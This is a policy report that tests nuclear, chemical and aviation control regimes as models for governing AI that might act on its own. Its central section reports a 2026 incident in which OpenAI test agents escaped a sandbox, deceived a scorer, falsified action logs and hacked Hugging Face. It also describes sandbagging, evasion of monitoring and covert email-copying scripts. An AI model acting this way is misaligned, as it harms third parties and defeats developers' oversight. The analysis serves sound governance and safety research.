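# AI as an Autonomous Actor and the Precedents in International Technology Control

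## What control regimes assume about people and machines

A control regime consists of a treaty or set of rules that limits or supervises a dangerous technology across borders, and the bodies that apply it. Such regimes cover nuclear material, chemical weapons and civil aircraft, among other things. Since at least 2019, scholars, company heads and diplomats have proposed one for artificial intelligence (AI). Three existing bodies illustrate how control regimes work.

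The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), established in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn their nuclear material into bombs. It also publishes non-binding safety standards, which many states write into their own law. It cannot punish a state that cheats and can only report the case to the United Nations (UN) Security Council.

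The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague applies the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, under which states gave up making, storing and using such weapons. Its inspectors visit member states regularly and can come at short notice when a state is under suspicion. The OPCW depends on the Security Council and its own member states for serious penalties.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common standards for aircraft, crews, airports and air traffic control. It audits how well governments supervise aviation, but governments themselves license pilots and ground aircraft.

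The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has attracted the most interest as a model for AI, and its origin explains much of what it can do. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) traces the agency to a failed plan of 1946, in which the United States, Britain and Canada proposed to hand all of atomic power, from the raw materials to the running of power plants, to one international organisation. The Soviet Union distrusted Western motives and refused. Seven years later, President Eisenhower proposed instead that states receive nuclear technology for peaceful purposes in exchange for renouncing the bomb. The IAEA came out of that bargain. It relies on a promise by governments, and it sends inspectors because a government may break its promise.

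### The proposal for an "IAEA for AI"

The academic proposals came first. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found that they often used the IAEA as a model, as Nindler did in 2019 and Chesterman in 2021. Chesterman imagined an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would prohibit states from developing lethal weapons that lack meaningful human control, or AI systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. States would also have to prevent the deployment of any system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. At the time he saw no immediate danger of an uncontrollable AI, and thought the most one could realistically expect was agreement on the principle, with periodic reviews.

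The idea of an IAEA for AI reached a wide public in 2023. On 22 May Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the leaders of OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than people. They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment, and it could track computing power and energy use to find such projects. Three weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today" (China Daily, *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body*, 2023). Fortune (2023) explained that the model was attractive because the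 IAEA rests on expert knowledge and has some regulatory powers.

OpenAI's leaders wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. They did not specify whether the danger would come from people who abuse such a system or from the system itself. They listed how to make superintelligence safe as an open research question, separate from the agency.

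### Misuse, accident and loss of control

AI can do harm in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Misuse is harm that a person, company or state deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, a government misuses a system when it orders it to design a biological weapon.

An accident is harm that nobody intended and that comes from an error. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A wrong diagnosis could follow although doctor, patient and developer all wanted the right one. (More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations guided this report, which makes it the nearest thing to a common scientific baseline.)

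Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto rented servers abroad and keep running after its developers try to shut it down.

The third case mainly concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents as working with little to no human oversight. This matters because a person can decline to act on something foolish a chatbot writes, but an agent may have sent a payment or deleted files before anyone looks.

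Misalignment differs from loss of control, though the terms are often used interchangeably. A system is misaligned when it consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users intend. Misalignment is thus a property of the system, while loss of control describes the position of the humans. A misaligned system may never do any damage if it sits behind good protective measures (what a developer or operator does to keep an AI system within its limits). Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of trigger for loss of control, malfunctions that stem from misalignment and "pure malfunctions" that do not. On that view, operators could also lose control of an aligned system with an ordinary fault.

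Sources disagree about how bad things must get before the term "loss of control" applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour, prefers a scale: "deviation" for events with limited harm, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control for human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly still. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains control of anything and the AI involved is far less capable than a superintelligence.

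The choice of definition affects how an agency should be designed. An agency using the narrowest definition would prepare for a catastrophe with no past cases to learn from, while one using the widest would have to deal with much of modern life. The middle of Apollo Research's scale, which covers grave but containable events, looks the most useful because it gives an agency something to do both before and after an event.

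Experts also disagree about how likely any of this is. Some hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time; others consider even human extinction plausible. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not at the level required for loss of control. The report was published before the incidents of summer 2026, which the next section describes.

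Real cases will not always be easy to classify as misuse or autonomous action. In a prompt injection attack, for instance, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page then acts against its own user. To the user, the agent appears to be acting on its own, but this is misuse by a person who may be quite hard to find.

### Safeguards, safety and security

Nuclear regulators divide their work in a similar way. Suppose a country keeps enriched uranium in a store. If its government secretly takes some for a bomb, that is diversion, the movement of declared material from peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes. The IAEA's safeguards, which are accounting and inspection measures directed at the state, exist to detect it. If a technician smuggles some out to sell, that is a failure of nuclear security, which covers theft, sabotage and unauthorised access by anyone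 other than the state itself, including insiders. If water floods the store and people outside receive a dose of radiation, that is a failure of nuclear safety, which deals with accidents.

Writers on AI do not keep the terms "safeguards", "security" and "safety" distinct. They commonly use "safeguards" for the filters and training methods by which a developer restrains a model, rather than for the inspection of states. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the prevention of nuclear proliferation as nuclear security, although the IAEA assigns most of that task to safeguards. This loose usage does little harm in a short article, but it does more in a proposal to copy the agency, because the three branches are designed for different opponents. Safeguards are designed for a government, security for a thief or saboteur, and safety for situations with no opponent.

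Safeguards correspond to misuse of AI by a state, and safety corresponds to AI error. Loss of control through misalignment does not fit any of the branches well. It resembles an accident because no human wanted the harm, but it also resembles a theft because something is actively working to get past the security measures.

### The argument that no precedent fits

From this misfit one can build an argument against taking any existing regime as a model:

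1. Existing control regimes govern passive instruments, things that do harm only through what people do with them.
2. Their inspections work by detecting and deterring human intent.
3. An AI system could act against its own developers, with no human intending the harm.
4. Therefore an agency copied from these regimes would miss that case.

The usual objections to the nuclear analogy leave out the possibility that AI could act on its own. Hatz collects five differences from the literature: software is intangible while uranium is physical, AI develops faster, private companies lead its development, compliance is harder to verify, and nothing like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Wasil does warn at the outset that AI could become powerful enough to subvert human control. But he then judges the IAEA and the OPCW by cases in which governments are accused, namely Iran's secret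 nuclear programme, Syria's breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Russia's alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine.

Those cases lend premise 2 some support. Sanctions brought Iran to negotiate because Iran had trade to lose, and the OPCW could suspend Syria's privileges because Syria had some. An AI system has no trade or privileges to lose. But the premise proves less than it seems to, because the threat of punishment can still make a developer careful, and a careful developer is less likely to lose control of a system. Deterrence stops helping only when the developer has done everything the rules require and the system still causes harm.

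Premise 1 is a claim about every regime, so one good counterexample would refute it. Uranium and nerve agents fit its description, but it is less clear whether a virus does.

The step to the conclusion is weaker than either premise. The conclusion is plausible if "copied" means that the new agency takes over only the IAEA's inspectorate. But it could also mean taking over everything the IAEA does, including setting safety standards and running an Incident and Emergency Centre, neither of which requires a culprit. Inspectors who track computing power, as OpenAI proposed, may also notice an unexplained use of it whether a person or an AI system is responsible, because the measurement doesn't depend on motive. And a founder can write uncontrollable AI into the agency's mandate, as Chesterman did with his ban. He left open how an inspector would recognise such a system when its developer has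 not.

The report first tests premise 3 against the record of what AI systems have done without instruction. The precedents that bear most directly on premise 2 are nuclear and chemical inspections, the rules against nuclear insiders, the conventions on nuclear accidents and the plans for asteroid defence. A human culprit is central to some of these and absent from others. The hardest cases for premise 1 are pilotless aircraft, disease outbreaks, laboratory organisms and computer worms, because all of them can continue without further human action. The report then returns to premise 3 to discuss the difficulty of telling a runaway system from an attack by a state, since an event that nobody can prove is hard to regulate. It also examines the texts in which governments have named loss of control since 2023. The conclusion comes after sections on how to design an agency and how far the precedents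 apply.

### Five questions for every precedent

A reactor treaty and a computer worm have little in common, but we can compare them by asking the same five questions about each case. These are whether the regime requires a human to be at fault, whether the hazard spreads by itself, whether it adapts, whether it anticipates countermeasures, and who must act when it escapes control.

The question about guilt separates rules triggered by identifying a wrongdoer from rules triggered by an event. Only the second kind is useful when the state and the developer have both complied.

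The time available to respond to a dangerous technology depends partly on whether it can spread on its own. A drum of nerve agent stays where it is until someone moves it, whereas an infection can pass from person to person without anyone intending it. For AI, the evidence of this ability up to early 2026 was mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what the researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also notes that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power.

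Adapting to a protective measure is different from anticipating it. Bacteria adapt to an antibiotic because the resistant ones survive it, but this happens only after the drug arrives, and they do not prepare for the next one. A burglar who has studied the guards' rota changes his plan before he meets a guard. He is a strategic adversary, an opponent that foresees a protective measure and chooses its actions accordingly. Traditional regimes expect only people to do this, but experiments have produced something resembling both adaptation and anticipation in AI models. When developers penalised attempts to evade oversight, models in some cases produced output that evaded the monitoring instead. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A test is less useful to an inspector if the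 system being tested can recognise it. These descriptions concern only outputs and their effects, so they do not require a view on whether the models have experiences.

The last question, who must act, is the most practical and perhaps the least settled. The IAEA's emergency centre passes on information and lets states ask for help, but the agency has no force of its own to send. With a runaway AI system, the duty might fall on the developer, the company that owns the servers, the state where the system began or the state where it now runs. International law gives a partial answer. According to Chesterman, a state owes others due diligence, meaning it must take reasonable measures against serious harm that arises on its territory and affects other states. If it has taken those measures and the harm still occurs, its remaining duty is to notify the states in danger, though he concedes that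 notification may not be enough to avert a catastrophic risk.

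## What AI systems have done without instruction

Premise 3 of the argument above is that an AI system could act against its own developers with no human intending the harm. The best-documented relevant case took place at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a long account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

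Both accounts rely heavily on the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The reasons the agents wrote there may not be what caused their actions.

### The Hugging Face incident

The incident centred on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, an agent receives a target program and one named weakness, which it must use to retrieve a hidden string called the "flag". The agents were instructed to use only the named weakness and warned that other methods would fail. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but it could fetch software from an internal package store that was connected to the internet.

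Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the named weakness, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. According to OpenAI, an agent left a note in the package store on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet through the store. One team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the managers who later handled the security response did not know what the team had seen. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store, and by 4 July their traffic had overloaded it and caused an outage. Security staff blocked the known route, withdrew the exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which incidentally erased the agents' messages. OpenAI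 then resumed its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

Starting on the evening of 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Late the next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the rebuilt store. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

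The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred from it that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them tried to deceive the scorer. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and handed out assignments. Some agents tried to replace their target program with an easier one, some to falsify the record of their own actions, and others to find out how the scorer worked.

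This last effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, because agents expected to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents became able to run commands on the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase took part. The agents reached dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

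Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. On 13 July Hugging Face shut out the rest. Three days later it announced that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

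OpenAI still did not know that the agents were its own. Some of them had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

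### What the agents were after

Early reports described the attack as a search for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues revised this account, arguing that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Many agents already had the flag and were confident that no legitimate solution existed, so finding answers was of limited use to them.

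The evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the primary motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. OpenAI still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. According to both accounts, the whole effort was pointless. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the flag, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the string it had calculated.

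In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside the task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". A few withdrew, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

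At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contain falsified records, in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The falsifications the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer. Agents also wrote often about getting past automatic security checks at both companies, but rarely about hiding from people. The investigators could not rule out that their searches had missed clearer cases.

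Some of the agents' conduct is hard to explain by their assigned task. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help others. One recorded that a step would help the board but not itself. OpenAI had trained some of its models to work in teams and suspects that the habit carried over to agents meant to work alone, which would explain what looks like a new goal. Agents also treated messages from their peers as authoritative. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent sent it a "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

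The agents chose this method without human instruction, but human decisions made the attack possible. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests, and it did not run its usual monitoring of chains of thought on these tests. It had also given many agents tasks with no known solution and no safe way to give up.

The independent findings are provisional. OpenAI confined the inquiry mainly to events up to 13 July, which left out the training runs in May and the later break-in to its own network. Fortune (2026) reported criticism of that restriction and of the investigators' short time on site. The investigators could not query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, which the investigators also used to read most of the transcripts. They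 warn that Sol made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could in principle have misled the investigators.

### Other cases in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, notes that Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the tests dated back to April and that Anthropic had misconfigured them. Misconfiguration seems to explain more here than at OpenAI, because the models were taking hacking tests and the faulty set-up apparently let them reach real organisations.

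Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* gives a longer list, which includes four companies that Anthropic's models hacked and three that Google's Gemini hacked during cybersecurity experiments. It adds government sites to the targets of OpenAI's agents and cites a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, since an incident could be anything from a forbidden web search to a break-in.

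Other cases at OpenAI look more like the system choosing its own methods. Some agents used an old wiki site to communicate even though their restrictions forbade it, and others attacked a software repository to try to upload malware.

According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote the scripts after a reset of its context, the text it has available to work from, but never ran them. None of the usual explanations fits this episode. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, but said it was uncertain.

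### What a controlled test adds

It is hard to tell which conditions mattered in an incident, because nobody varies them one at a time. OpenAI came closer to doing this in a later test, where it measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. This supports the view that the setting, rather than a fixed aim of the model, accounts for much of what happened.

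The result offers limited reassurance because OpenAI was testing its own product and its post gives the ratio without the underlying rates. A hundredfold reduction could also still leave some agents misbehaving in a large group. If, for illustration, 5% of 20,000 agents misbehaved in the bare test setting, that would be 1,000 agents, and the reduction would leave 10. Even a few could matter, since a single request for help was enough to start the message board in July.

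Good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Some models underperformed in experiments where high scores would bring restrictions. Such a model could also behave well only where its instructions resemble those of ordinary use. A critic can reply that the researchers put the incentive into the prompt, and that a model's response to what it has just read is poor evidence of a lasting goal. Neither OpenAI's test nor those experiments settle whether good behaviour carries over.

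OpenAI reviewed its training records and found a plausible cause of the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for successful results, then strengthened these habits. One agent, assigned to recreate a software package, broke into the testing interface, copied the original into its answer and received a high reward. The review does not prove the cause, because it covers a small part of OpenAI's training and used monitors that staff had improved with hindsight.

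### Instrument or actor

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from these events. Some deny that the agents acted in any interesting sense. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident, and that OpenAI credits its models with autonomy and intent they do not have. She thinks this framing relieves the company of responsibility and makes its product look powerful. Lawfare made a similar complaint about OpenAI's first statement, which it read as both an apology and an advertisement. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by Governance Intelligence, points out that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system followed the instructions in its prompt.

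Cools's first point is correct, but the second does not fit the record. The prompt told the agents to use one named weakness, and they spent days on other things instead. The *War Games* article, by a scholar of technology law, argues that software without specified limits will try every option that serves its goal. But OpenAI did specify a limit in words, and the agents discussed it at length while looking for ways around it. The argument works better for technical limits, which were plainly inadequate.

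By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the Hindustan Times, describes "significant loss of control events" and expects that they could spread from cyberspace to financial markets. This camp's main concern is that the agents developed aims nobody had assigned, such as gaining access and credentials for the group to use. If more capable agents also learn to conceal their reasoning, better sandboxes may not be enough.

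Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued for the instrument view since the Knight First Amendment Institute published their *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which can transform society while remaining tools, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. In their September 2026 essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protective measures were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they also argue that controlling AI agents takes more than 30-year-old security practice, and that known methods will not keep up with more capable agents without further investment. Their proposals include making companies liable for what their agents do.

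Much of this dispute confuses the question of who is responsible with the question of what produced the behaviour. Fowler compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and holds the builders morally responsible. The comparison is useful because the laboratory is to blame for failing to contain the virus, even though nobody is using the virus as a tool. OpenAI can be negligent in the same way whether or not its agents had goals of their own.

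Premise 3 requires only that the agents caused harm no human intended, not that they had intentions in the human sense. On both readings, they caused such harm. Because OpenAI had not taken every reasonable precaution, the incident does not show whether a system would cause harm even if its developer had, which is the case that matters most for the design of an agency. OpenAI's own review found that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An inspectorate that required such monitoring might have prevented the attack without any theory of machine motives.

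### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Researchers could repeat the July experiment in a secure copy of the same environment, but with solvable tasks, an explicit ban on touching outside systems and an easy way to report a broken task. If the break-ins stopped, careless set-up would explain them, and the case for seeing the agents as instruments would be much stronger. If the agents kept gathering access and credentials that served no task, it would be hard to call them badly specified tools.

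The existing evidence partly supports each side. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which suggests that impossible assignments caused much of the behavior. But agents that had given up on their own task continued to help others, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face without a clear idea of how it would benefit them.

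Deceiving a scorer is an extreme way of getting a good mark, and a badly designed test can encourage it. An agent that hid its activity from its developers to keep an ability or avoid correction, with no mark at stake, would be much closer to the strategic adversary described earlier. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether the agent took active steps to deceive people, whether it would have done worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies address that cause. The inquiry into the July attack found little sign of deception aimed at people, and its terms excluded the other three questions.

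None of the known cases was an irreversible loss of control. The agents at OpenAI never copied their weights out of the company's infrastructure, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, so they always depended on machines that OpenAI could switch off. Hugging Face expelled them from its systems, and OpenAI later stopped the test runs and quarantined the internal model. The disclosed damage was limited, according to Scientific American. On Apollo Research's scale, the incident looks like a "deviation", or at most a mild case of "bounded" loss of control. The narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would exclude it. Russell's wider use of the term would include it, because the agents temporarily took over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

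Staff could stop the agents once they knew about them, but detection took eleven days from the first message on the July board. By then, the main coordinators had already stopped, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and the victim had cut off access itself. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that stopping these agents does not show that humans will retain control over more capable ones.

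## How nuclear and chemical inspections catch a state that cheats

Premise 2 of the argument against existing regimes is that inspections work by detecting and deterring human intent. An inspector can detect that plutonium is missing without knowing who took it or why, but the threat of exposure deters only someone who is deciding whether to take it. IAEA safeguards are a good case for examining detection and deterrence separately because the agency has published its methods in great detail.

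The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for the agreements that states without nuclear weapons conclude under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Each of these states accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection.

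The words "purposes unknown" count against premise 2, because a state that cannot account for its plutonium is in trouble under the agreement even if nobody can show that it wanted a bomb.

### What a state declares

Nuclear inspections begin with the state's own accounts of its material. Each state reports to the IAEA what it holds, where it holds it and every later change. It also describes the design of each plant so that the agency can decide where to measure. The IAEA calls these declarations the basis of its verification, and INFCIRC/153 requires inspectors to check the state's findings with independent measurements.

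Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that could be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass. How soon the agency wants to detect a diversion depends on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*. The last column gives the agency's traditional timeliness goals.

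| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

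In the first row, the goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state that had prepared everything else in advance could finish the metal parts before the inspection meant to catch it. The conversion times are cautious because they assume that the necessary plants already exist and that the state has tested its processes, but they leave little room for error.

### The material balance

For each area of a plant, the inspectors compare what the books show with what is physically there. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

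MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the material received, Y is the material shipped, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 540 kg. Its MUF is 500 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 540 = 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity.

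Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero at a plant that handles countable objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies. At a plant that handles liquids and powders, inspectors learn almost nothing from the presence of MUF alone, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to pipes. The IAEA's standard for plutonium reprocessing plants, which dates from the 1970s, is an uncertainty of 1% in the material balance. For a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, each roughly enough for one nuclear weapon.

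The 80 kg is one standard deviation. The IAEA generally keeps the probability of a false alarm at around 1%, so if measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the alarm must be set at 2.33 standard deviations, or about 186 kg. A state that removed 8 kg over the year would have about a 1.3% chance of setting it off, compared with around 1% for a state that took nothing. The balance alone would give inspectors a 90% chance of detecting a diversion only if the state took nearly 290 kg, enough for some 36 weapons.

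Closing the balance more often helps somewhat. If the same 1% applied to each month's throughput, the uncertainty would fall to about 7 kg, and a sudden removal of 8 kg would trip the alarm about 13% of the time. But the state could instead take a smaller amount each month, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Repeated measurement reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a badly calibrated scale that reads slightly low all year.

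The balance is weak at large plants even for the material it was designed for, and it fails in a more basic way for a trained AI model. Suppose a data centre holds one copy of a model's weights in January, brings in none, sends out none and still holds one copy in December. Its MUF is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. If a person or an AI agent had copied the file to a server abroad in March, the original would still be in place, so a physical check in December would find one copy and the balance would again be zero.

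The equation works for plutonium because plutonium that turns up in one place must have left another. Reactors create new plutonium, but operators can calculate how much and record it as an increase. Copying a file, however, leaves no measurable trace in the original. A regulator could require developers to record every copy as a new item, but there would be no independent measurement to expose a false entry. Some agents in the July incident at OpenAI falsified the records of their own commands.

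### Seals, cameras and inspectors

To supplement the accounts, IAEA inspectors put tamper-indicating seals on containers and doors, and use cameras and radiation detectors to cover the periods when no inspector is present. These measures are meant to maintain what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. If inspectors weighed a drum last year and its seal is intact, they don't need to weigh it again.

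This part of the system applies to AI better than the accounts do. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it out of the building over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. A cap on outgoing traffic, with a sensor that the developer's software cannot alter, would be reasonably equivalent to a sealed door.

If the cameras at a plutonium store fail for a night, inspectors can find out whether any plutonium is missing by measuring it again. If the traffic sensor at a data centre failed, checking that the model's weights were still there would not be enough, because someone could have copied them and left the originals in place. Every gap in surveillance would leave permanent doubt about whether a copy exists.

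Inspectors also visit plants. The state normally gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection if the plant has plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and at least a week's notice otherwise, though the agency may carry out some inspections unannounced. The inspection time allowed each year grows with the square root of the amount of material. For the plant above, the limit is roughly 2,700 inspector-days, enough in practice for inspectors to be there continuously.

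They check a random sample instead of everything. The number of items to measure is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number that the state would have to tamper with to obtain the goal amount, and β is the probability of missing all of them. Suppose a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. A state that wants 8 kg must empty at least four. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, inspectors must measure 44 containers. For a 50% chance they need only 16. These figures assume that a measurement always reveals an empty container.

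Random selection matters because the designers of safeguards expected a strategic adversary. According to the IAEA's glossary, a state might hide a diversion by tampering with cameras, falsifying records, replacing fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Inspectors counter borrowing by visiting several plants at the same time. Neither random selection nor simultaneous inspection depends on the adversary being human. An AI agent that doesn't know which logs an inspector will check cannot limit its falsification to the logs that will go unchecked.

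But an AI model, unlike plutonium, may change its behaviour when an inspector is watching. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee. He compares six arrangements, from software that advises judges on sentencing to the voluntary commitments of AI companies, and includes the IAEA as an analogy. With a simple statistical tool, the obstacle to evaluation is a trade secret, which a court can order disclosed. With the most capable models, which can detect an evaluation and adjust to it, even full access to the weights and training logs does not remove the obstacle. Rost offers this as a hypothesis based on one analyst's ratings, and he grants that the arrangements for the most capable systems may simply be badly designed. His point about disclosure is still a serious one for any inspectorate modelled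 on the IAEA, because disclosure is most of what a safeguards agreement requires of a state.

### From path analysis to the Security Council

The agency uses acquisition path analysis to decide where to concentrate its inspections. Its analysts work out every plausible path, or sequence of steps, by which a given state could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-ready material. For example, a state might divert declared spent fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant, and convert the product to metal at a secret site. The agency then plans its inspections to have a good chance of detecting a step on each path.

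The IAEA's glossary adds that this analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow any of the paths. The analysis covers only what is technically possible. A regulator could apply the same method to an AI system by listing what it would need to run outside its developer's control, such as its own weights, a way to send them out, a computer to run on and a way to pay for it. The regulator could then place a check on each of these without a theory of the system's goals.

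The pace would be different for AI agents. Nuclear paths take weeks or months, and inspections are timed accordingly. The July agents found credentials and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by the next day. Monthly inspections would be useless against such a path, so most of the checking would have to be automatic.

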